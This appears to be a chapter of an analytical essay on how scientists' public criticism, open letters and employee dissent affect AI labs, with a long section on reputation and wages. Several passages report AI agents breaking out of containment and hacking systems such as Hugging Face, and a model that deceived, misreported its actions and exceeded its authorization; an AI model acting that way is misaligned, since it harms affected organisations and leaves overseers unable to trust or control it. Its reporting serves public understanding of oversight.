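A week later, researchers at competing labs complained. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, wrote that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing documentation "reckless". Both worked for companies that would gain if customers distrusted xAI, as Barak acknowledged. By Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, listeners should have discounted their opinions, but they could check for themselves whether xAI had published a report.

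The critics' own employers had an imperfect record. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available. These lapses made the rebuke easier to call hypocritical. But xAI's rivals still mostly published such reports, so xAI stood to lose more esteem by not doing so, like Brennan and Pettit's dog owner who fails to clean up when the neighbours do.

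xAI published a report on Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the release, along with a framework for managing serious risks. It had promised to finish the framework by May. The EU is the main alternative explanation for the timing. Rules for general-purpose AI models took effect there on 2 August, and two days earlier xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. The code requires companies to send safety reports to European officials, but it requires them to publish a summary only in some circumstances. European law therefore explains why xAI wrote down its tests better than it explains why it put them on the internet.

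The company published reports on further models that autumn. At the turn of the year, users discovered that Grok would produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. xAI restricted the feature in January 2026, after regulators in several countries had opened investigations or threatened action and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. The researchers had got the document they asked for, but it did not keep xAI from releasing a feature with obvious potential for abuse.

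### A claim about Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website cataloguing the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, and LeCun made fun of it. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the model had found the solutions in the literature.

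Bloom's authority came from running the list on which the claim depended, not from a major prize, and any mathematician could confirm what he wrote by opening the papers. No regulator or customer took an interest, and competitors mocked OpenAI only because Bloom had already shown that the claim was wrong. Among the AI cases, this is the clearest example of outside criticism working by itself, although OpenAI conceded very little. It deleted a false statement but changed no model, contract or test.

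The correction seems to have lasted. A month later, Bubeck and Weil published a paper with several mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, who had started the Elsevier boycott. The paper presented the Erdős results as literature search. Models solved open Erdős problems within months, so Bloom's correction applied only to the original announcement and not to what AI could do later.

### Appeals to the whole industry

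In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed it, and more than 30,000 others eventually did too. No lab agreed to pause. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next major model, and in July Musk launched xAI.

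In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the letter lacked technical detail, but also that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He presented this as the company's existing plan and promised nothing. Someone who checked only whether OpenAI began training GPT-5 during those six months could easily have mistaken the letter's failure for a success.

The institute published a more drastic appeal in October 2025. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. Six days later Altman said that OpenAI aimed to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

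The labs eventually paused some work, though after accidents. In July 2026 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it had halted some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's tighter safeguards to the Hugging Face incident, early signs that its coming model Astra might be able to carry out extremely damaging cyberattacks, and rapid progress in its own research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic disclosed a several-week pause in training some unreleased models after two incidents reported in late July.

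Critics may have influenced how OpenAI described its pause. Fortune observed that the word "pacing" echoed a public letter that safety experts had signed after the hack. A company that adopts its critics' vocabulary has not necessarily taken their advice, but the earlier campaigns may have made pausing seem respectable for a lab, though nobody can measure that effect. Anthropic's history also suggests that no such norm had taken hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that the company had once committed to pausing if its models became too powerful to control, but withdrew the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. Five months later, it stopped anyway because of how its own models had behaved.

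Bengio addressed the Security Council on 23 September 2026, after these pauses. He wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicine and aviation, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to release, and report every security incident. He answered "They can" to companies that had been saying they would slow down if they could.

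The scientists' letter of 13 October was narrower. About 400 of them asked for an international body that would set standards for containing AI models during tests and record each failure. Every report would eventually become public. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told the Canadian news site BetaKit that its drafters had first consulted people in both AI and security.

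Some apparent responses to the letter predate it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun work on a standards body by 16 September, a week before the speech and four weeks before the letter, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, proposed an international "technology stability board", with a role in reporting incidents, two weeks before the letter.

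The most direct reply from an executive was hostile and came before the letter. In September, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips most labs use, said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, notes that Huang also dismissed as unscientific Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Yet in the same interview Huang said that labs should not release AI they cannot control. That practical position is close to Hinton's, though Hinton may not have persuaded him of it.

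### OpenAI's cancelled model

On 28 September, five days after Bengio's speech, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. A photograph in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026) shows Altman at the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September. Someone who knew only these dates might credit Bengio with the cancellation.

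OpenAI explained the cancelled October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra by citing the model's own test results. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it also fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it went beyond what users had asked without checking with them first.

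Jain's account is not conclusive, because OpenAI had several other reasons for caution. One of its agents had gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave OpenAI a strong interest in avoiding another scandal. In September, after resignations at the labs had alarmed the public, Altman also joined other executives in calling for slower development. It would have been awkward for OpenAI to release a model a few weeks later that had failed its own tests.

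The Wall Street Journal reported the model's cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it. This is weak evidence that OpenAI did not cancel the model to satisfy critics, because a company that wanted credit would more likely have announced the decision itself. However, executives sometimes leak good news to newspapers.

The release of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September is better evidence, because outsiders had objected to that model in particular. It revealed much less of its reasoning than other frontier models, so people would find it harder to notice when it was planning something harmful. AInauten's *Researchers fear safety disaster ahead of OpenAI’s Astra release* summarises a report that some researchers considered this one of the worst developments for AI safety so far. OpenAI spent weeks strengthening its safeguards before releasing the model, which Scott described at launch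 as hiding more of its thinking than any before it. Within one month, OpenAI released a model that outside researchers had warned about and cancelled another, which had failed the company's own tests, before outsiders could have examined it.

No public evidence connects outside criticism to the cancellation. Internal messages could provide some, for instance by showing that managers discussed how critics would react to the test results. Earlier criticism may have helped persuade OpenAI to set a standard for honesty that a model could fail, but OpenAI may just as well have set it because it wanted customers to be able to trust what its agents told them.

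### Which demands succeeded

Ten campaigns since 2018 differ widely in what the critics wanted and in who else was pressing the company.

| Critics and date | What they asked | Other pressures | What the company did | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,179 academics, May–June 2018 | That Google end Project Maven and renounce military AI | More than 4,000 staff signatures; resignations | Declined to renew (1 June 2018); renounced weapons (7 June) | Until February 2025 |
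| 4,300 academics and other supporters, 2020–21 | That Google explain its rejection of Gebru's paper and protect academic freedom | Nearly 2,700 staff signatures; press coverage | Changed some procedures (February 2021); published no findings | Main demand not met |
| Bengio, Russell and 30,000 others, March 2023 | That all labs pause training beyond GPT-4 for six months | Growing government interest in AI | No lab paused | Nothing to last |
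| Hinton and about 30 others, April 2025 | That two attorneys general keep OpenAI under non-profit control | The attorneys general's legal power; Musk's lawsuit; a non-profit coalition | Kept non-profit control (5 May 2025) | Yes, without the profit cap |
| Barak and Marks, July 2025 | That xAI publish its safety tests of Grok 4 | New EU rules; Grok's antisemitic posts | Published a report (20 August 2025) | Further reports that autumn |
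| Hinton and about 100 others, August 2025 | That OpenAI answer seven questions on its restructuring | The attorneys general's review | Gave no point-by-point answer | Nothing to last |
| Bloom and other mathematicians, October 2025 | That OpenAI correct a claim about Erdős problems | Mockery from rivals | Withdrew the claim within days | Yes |
| Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | Few | No lab changed course | Nothing to last |
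| Bengio, 23 September 2026 | Licences, proof of safety, incident reports and insurance | Break-outs; resignations; state and federal pressure | No known direct response | Too early |
| About 400 scientists, 13 October 2026 | An international body to record containment failures | Break-outs; plans for a standards body already under way | No known commitment | Too early |

Four of the six campaigns aimed at a single company succeeded, in the sense that the company did a substantial part of what the critics wanted, for whatever reason. None of the four campaigns aimed at the whole industry did. If the target made no difference and the four successes were spread at random among the ten campaigns, all four would be single-company campaigns about 7 per cent of the time. This suggests that the target may matter, but the figure depends on how each campaign is classified. If Google's staff deserve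 all the credit for Maven, so that it no longer counts as a success for scientists, the figure rises to 17 per cent. If the attorneys general also deserve all the credit for OpenAI's change of plan, it rises to 33 per cent, which would be little evidence of a pattern.

The cost formula also predicted that companies would make small concessions more readily than large ones. A simple count of the single-company campaigns does not support this. Two of the four demands for small concessions succeeded, those to xAI and about the Erdős claim, while Google refused to account for its treatment of Gebru's paper and OpenAI did not answer the seven questions. Both demands for larger concessions succeeded, but 4,000 employees helped in Google's case and two attorneys general helped in OpenAI's.

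The details fit the prediction better than the count does, because in each case the company conceded the part that cost it least at the time. Greene put the value of the Maven contract at only about $9 million, although according to internal emails later reported in the press, the work was expected to grow to as much as $250 million a year. Google gave up the weapons pledge once military AI had become a much larger business. OpenAI let the non-profit keep control but removed the limit on investors' returns.

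These ten campaigns also don't show whether broad appeals fail because they ask too much or because they address the whole industry. Three of the four appeals to the whole industry asked labs to delay, license or abandon their main product, and they might have failed just as badly if they had been addressed to one company. The fourth, the October 2026 letter, asked labs to report all their accidents to an outside body. Reporting an accident takes little effort, and the labs were already disclosing some of theirs. If they agree, that would suggest that broad appeals can succeed when they ask for little, but by early December the labs had had less than eight weeks to respond.

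### How fame distorts the record

People tend to remember criticism of a single company when the company gives in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists make 100 specific demands of AI companies and 10 succeed. If 80 per cent of the successes and 5 per cent of the failures become well known, a researcher working from famous cases will find 8 successes and 4 or 5 failures. The researcher will then estimate a success rate of about 64 per cent, when the real rate is 10 per cent. Such a researcher would miss cases like the seven questions to OpenAI in August 2025.

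Appeals to the whole industry, by contrast, become famous before anyone knows whether they will work. Newspapers covered the pause letter on the day it appeared because of who had signed it, so its failure is as well known as a success would have been. This difference in publicity alone could make specific demands look more effective than broad ones, even if both worked equally often.

Some successes never become public, as Baron warned about boycotts. For example, a scientist may privately talk a former student out of a dangerous experiment. Leaving out such cases makes criticism look less effective than it is.

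A fairer record would start with every public demand scientists made of a lab during a period chosen before anyone looked at the results. The four broad appeals would still provide little independent evidence, because many of the same people signed them and the same few companies ignored them. Ten famous cases are enough to disprove the claim that AI companies never respond to outside critics, since OpenAI responded to Bloom. But they are far too few to show how often companies respond, or how much a Nobel laureate's signature adds to a letter that 4,000 employees have already signed.

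## What reputation costs an employer: pay, applicants and departures

Google gave up Project Maven mainly because its employees objected. A bad reputation can also keep engineers from applying, or make them want more money to stay, and outsiders would rarely notice. Economists have long expected employers with bad reputations to have to pay higher wages. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) traces the idea to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned "exorbitant rewards" because the public looked down on their work. Smith thought that if opinion changed, more people would take these jobs and the pay would fall.

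The idea is hard to test because employers differ in many ways. A tobacco company may pay well because people dislike tobacco, because it makes large profits, or because its offices are in an expensive city. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly varying what they tell people about the same employer. Researchers who study the wages employers actually pay can cover millions of workers, but they have to correct for the other differences between employers.

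### Messages about a good employer

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, hired people on two websites without telling them they were in an experiment. One was Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for a few cents. Burbano posed as a company there and recruited 434 American workers, 342 of whom read a message about the company's gifts to charity. She then asked all of them which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept for interpreting an image. She drew a payment at random and gave the job only to workers who had agreed to that amount, so nobody could gain by overstating what they wanted. The lowest payment workers would accept averaged 14.0 cents among those who had read the message and 15.8 cents among the other 92, a difference of 11 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 per cent of the time.

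The best workers reacted most to the message. Without it, those with a perfect approval rating from past employers wanted about 7 cents more than everyone else, but the gap fell to less than 1 cent with it. If frontier researchers behave the same way, a bad reputation will hurt a lab most with the people who are hardest to replace.

But these workers may not have cared much about charity. When Burbano asked them afterwards how they had interpreted the message, those who took it as a sign that the employer was trustworthy wanted about 3 cents less than the others. People on Mechanical Turk have good reason to fear that a stranger will cheat them, whereas an engineer has little reason to fear that OpenAI won't pay. Hinton's warnings about human extinction have no bearing on whether it will.

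On the other website, Elance, which was for freelancers, Burbano worked with a real start-up that needed data typed into a spreadsheet. The 79 people who bid for the work asked for an average of $131 if they had read nothing about the company's values and $73 if they had read that it aimed to be socially responsible. A few very high bids account for much of this 44 per cent difference. After Burbano adjusted for differences between the bidders and removed the most extreme bids, the reduction was $28 or $33, depending on which bids were left out. The randomly assigned groups were also slightly unbalanced, since 46 per cent of the people who saw no message lived in the United States, compared with 26 per cent of those who saw one.

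Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, measured applications instead of wage demands. They set up a real data-entry firm and advertised on Craigslist in 12 American cities. They sent a job description to 1,103 people who enquired, and chose at random whether it offered $11 or $15 an hour. Some descriptions, also chosen at random, included four extra sentences saying that the firm worked at cost for charitable clients.

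| Share of enquirers who applied | No mention of charity | Charitable clients mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| $11 an hour | 30% | 38% |
| $15 an hour | 41% | 49% |

The four sentences raised the application rate by 8.4 percentage points, or about 24 per cent, and the extra $4 an hour raised it by 11 points. To attract as many people without the message, the firm would have had to pay about $3 an hour more. These estimates are rough, because each of the four groups had only 250 to 310 people. The standard errors for the separate groups imply that the message's true effect could plausibly range from 3 to 14 points, although the paper gives a much narrower range.

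The firm then hired 170 of the applicants to record potholes, litter and other details from photographs of streets. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that those who had applied after reading about the charitable clients were about 15 per cent faster than the others and slightly more accurate. This agrees with Burbano's finding that good workers respond most.

Burbano, like Hedblom's team, gave people good news about an employer they had never heard of. A scientist who criticizes OpenAI gives bad news about one of the world's best-known companies to engineers who have usually formed an opinion of it already, so a message of the same length should change fewer minds.

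### Staff who feel entitled to shirk

An employer whose good name lets it pay lower wages may lose some of the savings if its staff behave worse. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, argue that this happens. In the working-paper version, they employed more than 3,000 people and found that 20 per cent more of them shirked their main duty when the firm introduced socially responsible activities. Further tests suggested that the cause was "moral licensing", in which people who have taken part in something good feel free to behave badly elsewhere.

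Other researchers have found the opposite. Burbano and Chiles (2018) asked full-time American workers how they would behave, and those with a socially responsible employer were less inclined to lie to it, apparently because they would feel worse about it. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, but Hedblom and colleagues recorded behaviour. On days when they reminded their staff that the client was a charity, idle time fell by 42 per cent and accuracy barely changed. The effect probably depends on the job and on how easily people can cheat.

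Moral licensing would be most worrying at a lab that is proud of its caution, where an engineer might skip a safety check because the company seems responsible overall. Nobody has shown that this happens. If it does, a critic who lowers the staff's opinion of their employer could improve their conduct even if no one resigns.

### Pay for work that people think is wrong

Bengio tells engineers that their work may be wrong, which is different from telling them that their employer gives too little to charity. Schneider and colleagues come closer to this situation. In their model a worker accepts a job if

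w − c − θ·m ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c is the cost of the effort, m is how immoral people consider the job, θ is how much the worker minds doing something immoral, and u is what the worker would get from the best alternative. Criticism raises m, so workers with a high θ drop out first, and the company has to raise w until enough of the others accept.

How much extra a company must pay because of its reputation depends on the last person it needs to hire, not on what most engineers think. A lab that needs 500 people and can find 600 good ones who don't mind its reputation pays nothing extra, even if thousands of others would refuse. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* makes a related point about tea and coffee in the break room. Men might prefer one and women the other, but if both cost the employer the same, the preference doesn't affect the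 pay gap between men and women.

To test the model, Schneider and colleagues had 240 people in Zurich compete in groups of six for work as advisers. Each adviser told a client which of ten options to choose. In some groups the job was to give harmless advice. In others it was to falsely recommend the one option that paid the client nothing and took money from a UNICEF fund for treating children with malaria. Both jobs took the same effort, and everyone could see photographs of whoever took the job. Wages for the harmless job settled near 2.90 Swiss francs. The dishonest job paid 2.58 francs more on average, and the gap widened over 15 rounds, even though people who refused the job could see others earning the money.

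Before the market opened, the participants had played a dice game in which they could lie for money at other people's expense. Those who lied at least once offered to do the dishonest job 91 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the rest. When the advice was harmless, the two groups behaved alike. An employer that people consider immoral therefore pays more and ends up with less scrupulous staff.

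A second experiment, with 354 people, tested an argument familiar at AI companies, that if a conscientious person leaves, somebody worse will take their place. The job was to tell Americans, falsely, that gun violence was an uncommon cause of death among minors, and to move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. Computer players filled any of the four jobs that people didn't take, so refusing could not reduce the number of false statements. A person who took the job could pay 0.20 francs to reduce the transfer, which the computer players never did, so anyone who cared only about the result should have wanted the job. Yet people who had been honest in the dice game volunteered 79 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had lied. The harmful job paid about half a franc more than a neutral one.

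Some people, then, will pay to avoid taking part in harm even when their refusal helps nobody. A call to leave the labs could influence them without persuading them that resigning will make AI safer. Their departure may leave everyone else worse off. Across the harmful job and a beneficial version of it, the honest people chose the option that did more good, at their own expense, 40 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the liars. If researchers at a frontier lab resemble them, the first to resign will be those most likely to have limited the damage.

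However, the people hired for the harmful job paid to do better 34 per cent of the time, twice as often as those hired for the beneficial one. Schneider and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the higher wage meant people could better afford to be generous, or that they were trying to make up for having taken the job. Staff who remain at a publicly condemned company may therefore behave better than their willingness to stay would suggest.

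People wanted more pay for a harmful job than for a neutral one, but they did not accept less for a beneficial one. If that holds outside the laboratory, an AI company has more to lose from a bad reputation than to gain from a good one. This finding conflicts with Burbano's result, though Burbano's workers may have been responding to the prospect of a trustworthy employer rather than to the good it did.

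### Wages outside the laboratory

Schneider and colleagues also asked people in Switzerland how moral they considered various industries, and compared the answers with wages from a national survey for 2010 to 2016. In industries rated one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more immoral, hourly pay was 7 to 15 per cent higher, depending on which industries they included and who rated them. They controlled for factors including age, experience, managerial duties, location and the size of the industry. But weapons makers and lenders may pay well for reasons that surveys don't record, so these figures are weaker evidence of cause than the smaller sums in the laboratory.

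For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern asked biologists who were finishing their postdoctoral research about all the job offers they had received. He compared the offers made to each person. Comparing different people can hide how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish, because the most talented may get offers that combine that freedom with high pay. Stern found that employers that let their scientists publish offered about 25 per cent less pay.

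Scientists may accept part of this pay cut as an investment, because publishing can help them find a better job later. The firms that allowed publishing may also have differed from the others in ways Stern did not record. Still, the result is relevant because scientists earn their peers' respect by publishing. If biologists will give up a quarter of their pay partly for that respect, AI researchers might also give up money to keep the respect of Hinton or Bengio. But a researcher at a frontier lab can win wide admiration from colleagues whatever Bengio thinks, as Hume's remark about people and their own party suggests.

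The largest study, *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026), examined the pay of men in Sweden's private sector from 2001 to 2017. A group of 300 people rated 95 sectors by how environmentally sustainable they seemed. The study concentrated on men because the army had tested most of them at enlistment for reasoning and for personal qualities such as perseverance. Men in the fifth of sectors rated most sustainable earned 8.4 per cent less than men in other sectors who did the same kind of job and had similar test scores, schooling and home districts. For IT specialists the gap was 9.8 per cent.

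Men who take jobs in green sectors may still differ from other men in ways that the army's tests missed. Krueger and colleagues therefore followed men who moved between green and other sectors and compared each man's pay in one with his pay in the other. The gap fell to 5.1 per cent. It was similar for men who had worked at firms that were about to make mass layoffs, who were less likely to have moved by choice. Green sectors did not offer shorter hours, and their pay did not catch up later in a career.

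Differences between sectors could still explain some of the pay gap. Social work, education and recycling were all near the top of the green list, and people have many reasons besides the environment to accept low pay for working in a school. Comparing firms within an industry avoids this problem. Men at the firm with the best environmental rating in its industry earned 4.1 per cent less than men at its competitors. The gap was 1.6 per cent when Krueger and colleagues compared each man's pay with his own pay at other times.

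They also tracked damage to a firm's reputation with an index of press reports on its environmental, social and managerial failings. In years when the index rose, employees' earnings at the firm were 1.5 to 1.9 per cent higher. Of these figures, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of a public attack, because it compares the same firm before and after its reputation was damaged. But earnings included bonuses, and a firm in trouble may pay staff extra to work late on the crisis, or to stop them leaving for reasons unrelated to conscience.

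### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

Technology companies seldom publish how many people turn down their job offers, and the best-known exception, which concerns Facebook, came from a leak. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 report by the broadcaster CNBC that Facebook struggled to attract top talent afterwards.

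Former Facebook recruiters told CNBC that new graduates from leading universities accepted about 85 per cent of the company's job offers in the 2017–18 academic year, but only 35 to 55 per cent by December 2018. Facebook said the numbers were wrong and did not publish its own.

If the recruiters were right, this was a far larger effect than any in the wage studies. Reputation may not have been the only cause, because Facebook's share price fell by about a quarter during 2018 and the company paid its engineers partly in shares. Graduates also had equally well-paid offers from Google, Amazon and others, so they could refuse Facebook without losing much pay. Facebook still grew from about 35,600 employees at the end of 2018 to 44,900 a year later. A large company can apparently hire nearly all the people it wants despite a much lower acceptance rate, by making more offers. A frontier lab cannot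 do that so easily when it is looking for one of the few people who have trained a very large model.

### Moves between the AI labs

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers from online profiles, found in its 2025 talent report that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to make the opposite move. For moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one.

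These numbers fit the view that researchers prefer a lab with a reputation for caution, which is what had drawn Jacob Coxon from OpenAI to Anthropic. But growth explains some of them. If a lab of 3,000 people and a lab of 1,000 each lose 1 per cent of their staff to the other every year, thirty people will join the smaller lab and ten will join the larger, even if nobody thinks better of either. Anthropic was the smaller company and was hiring quickly, so more people would have moved to it than from it in any case.

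DeepMind's retention rate also counts somewhat against reputation as an explanation. It was almost as high as Anthropic's, although Google had dropped its promise not to build weapons a few months before the report. But the people in the figures had joined by 2023, and many had completed their two years before Google changed its policy. Some DeepMind staff in Britain had another reason to stay. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that their contracts barred them from working for a competitor for up to a year.

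Engineers had other reasons to choose Anthropic in those years. Its Claude models were popular with programmers, and people like to work on a product they use and admire. Its shares were also rising quickly. SignalFire partly credited the independence Anthropic gave its staff. SignalFire's figures cannot separate the effect of these attractions from that of the company's reputation for safety, and they predate the break-outs and resignations of 2026.

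An investigator also can't judge the effect of a call to leave all AI labs by counting moves between them. To learn whether Bengio's letter harmed the industry, they would need to count the people who left AI companies altogether and the students who never joined one.

### The pay contest of 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta showed how much a company could pay to overcome an engineer's doubts. Its latest model had disappointed developers, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began building a new research group largely from the staff of other labs. Sam Altman said in June that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few very senior posts came with such terms. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million.

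Several well-known researchers left OpenAI for Meta, so a company with a poor reputation among safety researchers could still recruit at the top of the field. Meta may have had to pay more because of that reputation, but it was also behind its rivals, and researchers would want compensation for giving up a place on a leading team. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of Deitke's second $125 million, if any, made up for either disadvantage.

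Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individuals and that many of its staff had refused them. This is perhaps the best evidence from the contest for researchers that some will give up large sums to stay at a lab they believe in. But investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Anyone who stayed kept shares that had roughly tripled in value in six months, and so gave up much less money by refusing an offer.

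Zuckerberg said in an interview that July that recruits to the new group asked for as many chips and as few direct reports as possible. AI researchers without enough computing power cannot test ideas at the scale that matters, so a lab can compete for staff with chips as well as pay. The need for chips also limits what universities and non-profits can offer people who want to leave the labs. LawZero, Bengio's organisation, may have an excellent reputation with a safety researcher but lack the computing power the researcher needs.

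Money and chips did not always keep researchers from leaving. In August, Wired reported that two researchers who had left OpenAI for Meta's new group had returned within about a month. They may have missed their old colleagues, preferred OpenAI's projects or disliked what they found at Meta. Any of these reasons could matter more to a researcher than a laureate's opinion of the employer.

### Applying a measured effect to a researcher's pay

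The Swedish result on bad news can give a rough idea of what public criticism might cost a lab. For a researcher who earns $1 million a year, a pay increase of 1.5 to 1.9 per cent is $15,000 to $19,000, about a third of the $50,000 assumed in the earlier cost formula. For 500 such researchers, the lab would pay an extra $7.5 million to $9.5 million a year. Deitke's reported package alone averaged about $62 million a year.

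This probably overstates the effect. Krueger and colleagues found that the pay gap between green and other sectors was about 16 per cent among the worst-paid men but only 3.3 per cent at the 95th percentile of wages, and frontier researchers earn far more than the wage at that percentile. Their index of bad news also covers specific reports, such as a spill or a labour dispute, while Hinton and Bengio mostly warn about harm that has not happened yet. Most people at the labs have heard these warnings for years and have taken the job anyway. In Schneider's model, those with a high θ have probably already gone elsewhere, and another open letter will not make the lab pay the rest much more.

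The true cost could also be higher. A Swedish firm can usually replace an accountant at the going rate, but a lab negotiates separately with each leading researcher, who may be one of a handful of people able to do the work and can ask for far more than an extra 1.9 per cent. People who are already rich may also demand more to do something they dislike, because $19,000 makes little difference to them. The wage figure also excludes the cost of replacing people who leave, which made up most of the total in the earlier example.

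A percentage may not even be the right thing to transfer. An engineer with an objection might want the same fixed sum at any salary, or might refuse any sum on principle. One participant in Zurich asked to leave the second experiment and gave up the earnings, although the experimenters had ensured that leaving could not change the final donations. No increase in pay would have kept that person, and a lab with several such people on an important team would lose them all.

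### Testing the effect of a famous critic

None of the studies described here isolates the effect of an eminent scientist's criticism on recruitment. In the studies by Burbano and by Hedblom's team, the employer praised itself. In the Zurich study, participants could see for themselves what the job involved. The Swedish index does not separate bad news that comes from a Nobel laureate from bad news that comes from a regulator or a trade union. Facebook's trouble began with newspaper reports and a whistleblower.

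An experiment with three groups of computer science students could separate the effect of a critic's eminence from the effect of the argument. All three groups would see the same job advertisement from a frontier lab. One would read nothing else, another would also read a page of criticism attributed to an unknown researcher, and the third would read the same page attributed to Hinton, who would have to agree to this. The difference between the last two groups in how many students applied would be the effect of eminence.

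If a third of students would normally apply and Hinton's name lowered that by 3 percentage points, an experiment would need about 3,900 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. Hedblom's team had 1,103 people in all, which was enough only because the effect they found was nearly three times as large. There are probably too few experienced frontier researchers in the world for such an experiment, and students' choices may be a poor guide to theirs.

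It is hard to measure the effect of Bengio's letter of October 2026 by comparing applications to the labs before and after it. The letter addressed all the frontier labs at once, so none of them can serve as the uncriticised comparison, and it appeared only a few weeks after Coxon's resignation, which may also have affected applications.

Stern's method would work better. Many researchers receive offers from two or three labs at once, and a study that recorded the pay, shares, computing power and prospective colleagues in each offer could estimate how much money a person gives up to avoid a particular employer. Repeating the study before and after a scientist singled out one lab would come close to measuring the cost of the criticism. The labs' recruiters already have much of this information, because they ask candidates what competitors have offered and why they turned an offer down. A lab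 that found the cost was high would have little reason to publish the result, because doing so would show its critics that they were succeeding.

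## Dissent and resignations inside AI companies in 2026

In 2026 hundreds of employees at frontier AI labs publicly raised concerns about their work, and several explained why they had quit. Few were well known outside the field, so the companies' responses help show how much a critic's influence depends on fame.

### The July letter

Employees had already tried that year to influence the labs' military work. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let it use the technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI then urged their own employers to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Google still signed its classified contract with the Pentagon in April. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a researcher describes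 resigning after objecting internally, without success, to the company's military and homeland security contracts. The researcher considered the restrictions in Google's contract even weaker than those in OpenAI's.

On 28 July employees of several labs published a broader statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition kept each of them from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

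The letter had 1,224 signatures a day later and 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. Andrew Trask compared an early count with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn, and estimated that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The proportion of researchers who signed was probably higher, because the LinkedIn totals include salespeople, lawyers and other staff.

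Only some of this was dissent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it within a day. Endorsing it committed the companies to little, and OpenAI's statement placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

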